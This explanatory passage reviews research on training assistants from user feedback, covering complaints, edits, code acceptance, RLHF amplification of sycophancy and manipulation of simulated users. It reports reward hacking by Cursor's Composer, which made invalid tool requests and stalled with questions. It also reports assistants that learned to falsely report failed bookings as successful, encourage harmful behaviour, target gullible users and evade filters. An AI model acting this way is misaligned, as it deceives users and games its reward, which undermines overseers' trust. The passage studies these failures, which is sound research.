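### Training on complaints

The same researchers tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They took 20,000 WildChat conversations in which a user had complained about a reply and had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, once without the complaint and once with it. They then fine-tuned two older seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of replies. MT-Bench tests models on 80 fairly short questions written for the benchmark, and WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users.

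| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved both models on the short questions but made both worse on the long ones, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. With LMSYS conversations, both models again got worse on long requests, but only Vicuna improved on short ones. On WildBench, random prompts worked at least as well as prompts that had drawn complaints. The gains there came from imitating a stronger model, and the researchers could have achieved them without user feedback.

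They suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. The training examples could cause this because GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint when it wrote the new reply, but the smaller model learned to produce that reply from the original prompt alone. For example, a user might ask for a packing list and then complain that it leaves out things for a baby. Training the model to produce the corrected list from the original request would teach it to include nappies on everyone's list.

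In DRIFT, Wang and colleagues take advantage of the fact that complaints are more plentiful than praise. They keep the criticised reply as the rejected half of a pair. For the chosen half, the current policy writes a fresh reply after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

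where $y^+$ is the new reply, $y^-$ is the criticised one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The loss falls as the policy, compared with the reference model, comes to favour the new reply over the old one. After each round, the improved policy writes new replies for the next.

Two rounds with about 10,500 such conversations raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. After a correction for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the apparent gain may have come from longer answers.

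A rival method that used praised replies as the chosen half did badly, falling to 37.9 on WildBench. The age of the replies may partly explain this, so the result doesn't establish that complaints are more useful for training than praise. WildChat's replies came from 2023 versions of GPT, so the rival method trained a newer model to imitate old replies, while DRIFT trained it to avoid them. None of the main comparisons used uncriticised old replies as the rejected half, which would have shown how much the complaints themselves added. GPT-4 assigned the dissatisfaction labels using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings, so the labels may reflect the tastes of the small minority of users who give such ratings.

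### Does the user know something the model doesn't?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are much more useful than these results suggest. They took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They wrote feedback explaining how to fix each of the 2,000 faulty versions, and also collected 1,000 real complaints. Two models revised the faulty answers with and without the feedback, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision solved the problem.

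| Problems solved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, it often missed the improvement. On real complaints where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, it preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Otherwise it called a tie or chose the uncorrected answer. It seemed to favour changes of style over changes of substance. A further test suggested that models are worse at judging errors they can't fix themselves. Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the error alone and 72% when it needed feedback.

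If so, a company that has a language model vet its users' complaints may throw out the ones that contain the most new information. But the evidence is weaker for real complaints than for planted errors. The automatic check of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 on planted errors. The check also tested whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which favors revisions written with the complaint in view.

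Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results to biased judges. That may be part of the explanation, since a reward model and GPT-4 judged those experiments. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the feedback to revise answers and didn't train a model, so they did not test what happens when a model has to anticipate a complaint it hasn't seen. Their filtering suggests that anticipating complaints would often be a mistake, because only 48% of the real complaints they extracted called for a change that would suit everyone who asked the same question. In the rest, the user did something more like asking for a pasta recipe and then demanding that it be vegan.

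Users can also know too little to give the feedback that training needs. *Learning through Discernment* reports 127 simulations of small Qwen3 models at work, some covering a year. In most, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When attempts were judged by their true outcomes, the model's average exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 but had fallen to 27 by day 14.

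A separate model that read users' reactions did better, but only if it did not mistake politeness for success. One version took messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as signs of success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, and the shopping model almost stopped buying anything. A stricter version ignored reactions that did not clearly show whether the attempt had succeeded. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to 9–22, although at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, but the experiments do not establish that this scarcity caused the decline.

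In a second setting, the models were used as customer service agents, and the simulated customers could not see whether a booking had really been changed. The model that classified the customers' reactions correctly recognised sincere thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. When a 1.7-billion-parameter agent was trained on the accepted conversations, its success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the success rate, to 13%, so the customers' mistaken thanks were not the only cause of the decline.

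Across 97 two-week shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces nothing but failures. The first night is a fairer test, since the models all started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and the model in that run never learned anything. These were tiny models with simulated users. A large assistant trained on millions of examples would be much less sensitive to one bad lesson, but its users still couldn't report failures they can't see.

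### Three ways to train on an edit

Suppose an assistant drafts this email: "Maria, I hope you are well. The report will be ready on Thursday. I am incredibly excited to share it." The user edits it and sends: "Maria, the report will be ready on Friday. I am incredibly excited to share it." *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to learn from such an edit. Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the draft and $y'$ is the edited version.

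Engineers can use the edited email as a target and train the policy to maximise $\log \pi(y'|x)$. This trains the policy to imitate every word of the email, including the words the user didn't change.

They can also treat the two versions as a preference pair, with $y'$ chosen and $y$ rejected, and apply the same loss as DRIFT. The sentence about excitement is in both versions, so its contributions largely cancel, and training concentrates on the deleted greeting and the new day.

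Engineers can also turn the edit into a penalty. The user deleted five words and replaced one, so the edit distance is 6. Dividing by the draft's 20 words gives a penalty of 0.3. Engineers can train a model to predict this penalty and then train the policy to keep it low. Unchanged words add nothing to the penalty, so this method treats them as approved.

Earlier work had used edits without retraining the language model. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Gao and colleagues that inferred a writer's hidden preferences from edits and applied them to later drafts through a separate module.

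Target texts are most useful when users edit thoroughly. Let $\pi_\star$ be the ideal policy, $q \circ \pi$ the distribution of texts that users produce by editing drafts from $\pi$, and $\gamma$ the smallest probability that a user rewrites a draft all the way to the ideal. Misra and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert \le (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert,$$

where the bars measure the distance between two distributions. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the edited texts may still be 80% as far from the ideal as the drafts were, and collecting more edits of the same drafts won't close the gap. Retraining and then collecting edits of the new drafts would help, and after five ideal rounds at most a third of the gap would remain ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

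The proof assumes that the user's ideal stays fixed. If reading drafts changes what users want, their edits can shrink because they have adapted to the model. In the logs, this would look the same as the model adapting to them.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods with language models playing users who had hidden style preferences. "Strong" users corrected every departure from their preferences, and "weak" users corrected only some. On summaries, training on target texts cut the average edit cost of later drafts from 0.95 to 0.54 with strong users, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 with weak ones. Training on preference pairs cut it to 0.83 with weak users but raised it to 1.08 with strong ones. Combining the two losses cut it to 0.21 and 0.36, but had no such advantage on emails. The researchers did not test the cost-based method.

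Changing "Thursday" to "Friday" raises the hindsight problem again, because the request may not have told the model which day was right. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found this to be common in medicine. They analysed a sample of 30,000 patient encounters for which an AI product had drafted notes, and estimated that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited gained at least one piece of information that the model's input did not support. The clinician might have remembered something from the examination or seen a new test result.

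The researchers could not release real edits, so they created artificial ones for hospital discharge summaries by having GPT-5.5 revise each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. Fine-tuning on all the edits helped three models cover more of what clinicians considered important, but it also made them fabricate more. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before fine-tuning, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage and lost little or no accuracy.

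This filtering relies on a language model to spot unsupported edits. The model agreed with clinicians about 78% of the time on that task, but only 52% of the time when separating personal preferences from improvements that would suit everyone. The artificial edits also don't capture how a draft can influence what its editor wants to say, because they moved drafts towards summaries that clinicians had written without seeing any draft.

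### Code assistants that train on acceptance

Programmers give simpler feedback when they accept or reject suggested code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

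$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the policy should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions, but if both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$).

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks, and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in an A/B test its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They also describe two cases of reward hacking. Engineers had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so it learned to avoid penalties by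 making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed this only because they were tracking how often Composer edited code.

The Composer team argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is plausible when a failure is obvious, but code can also stay in a project because nobody has checked it.

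### What does unchanged text mean?

The user who wrote to Maria corrected the day but left "incredibly excited" unchanged. They may have agreed with the phrase because they were excited and happy to say so. They may have been in a hurry and never considered the last sentence. Or they may have found the phrase acceptable, though they probably wouldn't have written it unprompted, which would be anchoring (the pull of a starting point on a later judgement). The logged edit is identical in all three cases, but only agreement is a good reason to train the next model to write this way.

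In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each opinion, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of the time one reason they gave was that it expressed their opinion better.

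Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been written rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. Haste may explain why they edited so little, but it poorly explains their preference for the AI-assisted versions, since they had already finished a paragraph of their own. In a follow-up experiment, writers who were told about these distortions edited no more often.

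Unlike those writers, people who ask an assistant for a draft usually haven't put their own views into words before seeing the AI's, so the draft can influence them more. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave some of their 1,506 participants a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

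In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues traced how this happened by analysing 1,291 sessions from that experiment and interviewing 19 people who had used a similar assistant. Participants who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even when the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves. One interviewee said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Interviewees still felt in full control because they could always change the text. An assistant designed to take sides probably has more influence than an ordinary one. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), an experiment with 47 people, seeing an AI suggestion raised the overlap between participants' vocabulary and the AI's only from 0.093 to 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effects came mainly from the task in which the AI gave a complete answer.

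Comparing a draft with its edit will miss some of the model's influence, since even a passage the user rewrote may follow the draft's choice of topic. Editing time could help identify haste. A user who sends a long email two seconds after receiving the draft has not read it closely. To measure anchoring, a company could randomly vary whether the draft contains a given phrase. Suppose 90% of users keep "incredibly excited" when the draft contains it, but only 5% add something similar when it doesn't. Including the phrase in the draft then raises its use by 85 percentage points. Ordinary edit logs would provide only the 90% figure, which would make the phrase look very popular.

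Reducing this influence can make an assistant less popular. Röttger and colleagues trained reward models to select drafts that stayed closer to the writer's actual stance. The selected drafts distorted opinions less, but writers accepted them less often. A company choosing by acceptance rate would therefore have kept the system that distorted opinions more.

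## Why does training on approval produce sycophancy?

There is evidence that people sometimes reward an assistant for agreeing with a mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. The researchers had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but its effect was modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Being more truthful also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

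The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive replies that endorsed the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, the model still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake and could not look anything up.

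Those models are now several generations old, and the effect of training on them was mixed. Choosing replies with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning. The results showed that approval can favour agreement, but they did not establish when training on approval makes agreement more common.

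### A small preference, multiplied

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answered that question mathematically. They start from the usual training objective, reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. If training found the exact optimum, the new policy would be

$$\pi_k(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}.$$

Here $k = 1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. $Z_k(x)$ is the average of $e^{k\,r(x,y)}$ over the starting policy's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Shapira and colleagues call this a tilt towards high-reward replies.

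An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. Suppose that raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correct one pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that produces this preference is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49.$$

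Give every correct answer a reward of 0 and every agreeing answer 0.49. At optimisation strength $k = 2$, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by

$$e^{2 \times 0.49} \approx 2.66$$

and leaves the weight of correct answers unchanged. If the starting model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, the new weights are $0.30 \times 2.66 \approx 0.80$ for agreement and $0.70$ for correction. The trained model therefore endorses the belief with probability

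$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.70} \approx 0.53.$$

The model usually corrected the user before training and now usually agrees, although 38% of the raters' choices favored correction. The rate of agreement can even exceed the raters' own 62%, and would reach 75% at strength 4. A company would get the same 75% by running two rounds at strength 2, with the second starting from the model the first produced, because each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.66.

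A constant rater bias toward agreement is enough to make each model more sycophantic than the last, even if users never change. Rising sycophancy therefore does not by itself show that the assistant has shaped users' ratings. If using the assistant also made people fonder of agreement, the multiplier would grow with each round of training.

### When optimisation makes agreement more common

The general result does not need every agreeing answer to have the same reward. Let $A(x,y)$ equal 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in the rate of endorsement is

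$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\big(A,\, e^{k\,r}\big)}{Z_k(x)}.$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to carry larger weights than the others. Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side can also be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_k(x)},$$

where $p$ is the starting rate of endorsement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. With the numbers from the example, this is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (2.66 - 1)/1.50 \approx 0.23$, which is the rise from 30% to 53%.

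The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when a model almost always corrects a mistake, so training increases sycophancy only slightly. If the starting model endorsed the muscle myth only 2% of the time, the same reward gap would raise the rate to about 5%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the starting model sometimes endorses the mistake and sometimes corrects it.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{k\,r}$ is close to $1 + k\,r$, so only average rewards matter. Sycophancy then rises if agreeing replies have a higher mean reward than correcting ones, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition. Strong optimisation gives more weight to rare replies with very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing replies always earn 1, while corrections earn 0 with 90% probability and 3 with 10% probability. Agreement has the higher mean, and training at strength 0.5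 raises it from 30% to 34% of replies. At strength 2, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the rest, and agreement falls to 7%. A few very appealing endorsements could raise agreement instead, so a short trial run with a strong penalty may not predict the outcome of full training.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of this result for best-of-N selection, the method Chai Research used to choose among four candidate replies. Best-of-N depends only on how the rewards rank the candidates, so if every agreeing reply scored even slightly higher than every correction, best-of-four would return an agreeing reply whenever the model produced at least one. For a model that agrees 30% of the time, that would happen 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$). In practice, the scores of agreeing replies and corrections overlap, which weakens the effect.

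### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favour agreement. For these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log-odds of choosing agreement:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing reply wins})}{P(\text{correcting reply wins})}\right].$$

If data is unlimited and the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. In the muscle example, both are 0.49.

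A simple count of wins can be misleading, because rare but lopsided losses weigh heavily in an average of log-odds. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where that reply is absurd. Agreement still wins 56% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is slightly below zero, so weak optimisation would make agreement a little rarer.

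Raters' choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the proof subtracts an error term. A bias of 0.49 still guarantees a reward gap if the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 20% and 80% and the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 8 percentage points on average.

The theory does not explain why raters would be biased. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find agreement kinder even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and so think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason is common, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They did not test this conjecture, but it matters for user feedback because a user who gives a thumbs-up is nearly always rating an answer to their own question.

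Collecting more ratings would not remove a bias that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on auditing raters, argues that the conditions under which people rate may push many of them in the same direction. If so, a company that checks quality by measuring how often raters agree would mistake the shared bias for reliable judgement.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

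To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

The three reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across the models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The models favoured correction on the majority of prompts, where optimising against them should reduce sycophancy.

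The researchers tested this prediction by applying best-of-N selection to a different chat model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Some match was expected, because the same reward model had measured the gaps and selected the replies. But gaps measured on one model's replies also predicted the direction of change in another's, which is more informative. In a separate comparison, a model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

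The 30–40% figure is less certain than the theorems. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of replies and to be accurate in the other. The agreeing replies may therefore have been warmer or more assertive, and the comparison did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no clear false belief to correct, such as a question about the model's favourite colour that suggested blue.

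### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, engineers can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained policy, measured by KL divergence, without being more sycophantic than the starting one. They prove that there is exactly one, and that engineers can obtain it by training on the corrected reward

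$$r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

on prompts that contain a false belief. In the muscle example, $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2.66 \approx 0.49$. The penalty cancels the raters' bias, and the trained model endorses the myth 30% of the time, as it did at the start. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero.

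The adjustment does not change the rest of training. Training still favors a clear correction over a muddled one, because both have $A = 0$ and neither is penalized.

But 30% is still a high rate of endorsing a falsehood. The penalty only stops the rate from rising above the starting model's. If a company had already released the model that agreed 53% of the time and started the next round from it, the penalty would hold the rate at 53%. To undo the increase from earlier rounds, the company would have to measure against an older model or set a lower target.

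The penalty also needs a detector that can tell when a user holds a false belief and when a reply endorses it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a soft endorsement can be hard to distinguish from a neutral reply. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the detector misses. Suppose, in the muscle example, that a fifth of the agreeing replies, or 6% of all replies, are too subtle for the detector at the start. With the penalty in place, subtle endorsement rises to 15% of replies and blatant endorsement falls from 24% to 21%. Total endorsement rises from 30% to 36%, but the detector's results would show an improvement because they include only the blatant cases.

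A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical at scale, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average sycophancy from rising, but sycophancy can still increase on some subjects if it falls on others. They did not train a model with either version.

An earlier experiment offers some evidence that the approach can work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic replies, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a chat model to assess 300 poems after the user had claimed to like or dislike each one. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the ordinary reward, but less so under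 the penalised one. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether replies became worse in other ways, and they caution that probes can be brittle.

### Manipulating simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what an assistant might learn to do to win approval besides endorsing false beliefs. They used language models to play the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, gave most of the feedback, and GPT-4o-mini replaced it in one setting where Llama's behaviour was not realistic enough. The assistant in the main experiments was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

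The training imitated a cycle of release and retraining. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They trained the assistant on these using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from single replies labelled good or bad. They repeated this with the updated assistant until ratings stopped improving.

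The four settings contained 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What users tended to reward | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
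| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | Play down the risks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the assistant showed almost no harmful behaviour in most settings, although it was already fairly sycophantic about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 model with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. KTO explores only by random variation in the assistant's replies, so the researchers had not expected it to overcome safety training so easily.

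In these first experiments every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This was unrealistic for therapy-style talk, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers then made only some users gameable. The backgrounds of these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while those of the others suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to the rest. The same model gave opposite advice to two users who differed only in these traits. The assistant also targeted gameable users when other details, rather than an explicit description of gullibility, distinguished the two groups.

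The amplification theorem helps explain why such a small group can matter. It applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the conversation reveals about the user. A policy can therefore respond to a positive reward gap among 2% of users even if the gap for everyone else is strongly negative. Pooled ratings would still look good. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find only two with gameable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

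Standard tests were not much help in detecting the effects of training on user feedback. Williams and colleagues ran a toxicity test and the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues on their trained models. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

### Safeguards that partly failed

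One safeguard was to add public safety data to every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations fell only slightly. But the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a company relying on them would have become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

Before training, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm score and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best across all settings.

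Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never suspect that this discouragement had a hidden cause, whereas they will eventually discover that a ticket does not exist.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed subtle manipulation. In therapy-style talk and political questions, it removed most of the clear cases, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. If users consistently give better ratings to the more harmful of two acceptable-looking replies, removing the worst examples leaves that pattern in the data.

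### What simulated users can and cannot show

These experiments show that an ordinary training method can teach a model to manipulate users without anyone asking for it, if some users reward manipulation and the conversation reveals who they are. They also show that particular safeguards can fail under those conditions. A simulation is well suited to showing both because the researchers know exactly which users are gameable, which a company could not know about its customers.

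The experiments cannot show how many real people resemble the gameable users. The researchers chose the 2% figure and wrote the instructions that determined what simulated users rewarded. Real users might notice the manipulation, complain or stop using the product. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm. User approval was also the main goal of training, whereas a company would usually combine it with other rewards, as Meta did when it gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3.

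The advice setting includes a simple form of shaped rating, because the assistant's first reply affects what the user does and then how the user rates the rest of the conversation. But the simulation assumed that the harmful action would turn out pleasantly, an assumption Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. None of the settings covered one person's use over months, and experiments with human users are needed to learn whether assistants change real people's later ratings.

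The researchers did not test their assistants on real people because this would have been costly and possibly unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority gives this kind of feedback. That is a reasonable argument for looking for targeted manipulation, but it gives no estimate of how much a company should expect to find.

### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

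The argument so far depends on raters favouring agreement when the user is wrong. Agreement is often correct, as when a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and a reward model that learned to contradict users would be worse than one that learned to agree with them.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how far each reply supported it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this method to hh-rlhf, votes from the public Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

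| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

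Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, which counts against the idea that people simply reward flattery. The Chatbot Arena figures are less reassuring because the preference there was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Those votes also came from real users, whose feedback most resembles what a company collects.

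A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, close to the 62% in the muscle example. If we treat that 59% as a reward gap in the same calculation, agreement would rise from 30% to about 47% at strength 2. For Community Alignment, it would rise to about 34%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the datasets mix valid and invalid claims and a more agreeable reply does not necessarily endorse a mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not measure the amplification directly. Their averages also would not reveal a small group like the 2% in the simulations.

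Many users also say they dislike flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users complained that constant praise slowed them down or made the assistant's judgement worthless. About 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions to reduce sycophancy, and some people had switched to another product.

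The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% was positive about it or related behaviour. Some people who were isolated or coping with trauma valued the reassurance. The researchers made these estimates by counting words in posts they found by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the figures do not measure opinion among ChatGPT users in general.

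Users who dislike praise can restrain sycophancy only while they keep giving ratings. If they leave for a competitor, the remaining raters would favor praise more on average, which would increase the measured bias $B$ and therefore the multiplier in the next round.

### Rewards that push the other way

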